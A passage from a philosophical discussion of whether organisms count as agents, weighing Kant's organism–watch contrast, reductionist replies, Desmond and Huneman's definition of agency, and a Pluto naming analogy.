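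Kant contrasted organisms, whose parts produce each other, with watches, whose parts come from a watchmaker. The twins are more like watches in this respect, so the argument gives no reason to see either as an agent. A bird and its chance duplicate would both have parts that produce each other, so we would have the same reason to see both as agents.

Reductionists can reply that how we come to use a concept doesn't settle what it applies to. A way of seeing that people can't help may be wrong, as when two equal lines look unequal, or right, as when objects look three-dimensional. So even if we can't avoid seeing stags as agents, there could still be an objective fact about whether they are.

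Desmond and Huneman would answer that seeing an organism as an agent isn't like an optical illusion, because it allows us to identify the organism as a whole. But Beck and Ramstead's algorithm could pick out a flame without attributing a purpose to it. Desmond and Huneman's definition of an agent doesn't mention a rational observer either. It requires a system to have a purpose, which they model as a particular state of the system. The system must also realise that state as fully as possible when the environment changes, and must itself be a cause of that realisation. If we can say what makes a state a system's purpose, a scanner in a lifeless grid could apply this definition.

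We would still have to decide whether to attach the word "agent" to that definition. In 2006 astronomers voted on what to call a planet, and Pluto stopped being one, but its size and orbit stayed the same. As with frames, our choosing a rule wouldn't affect whether a system satisfied it, and we could apply the rule to ourselves too.
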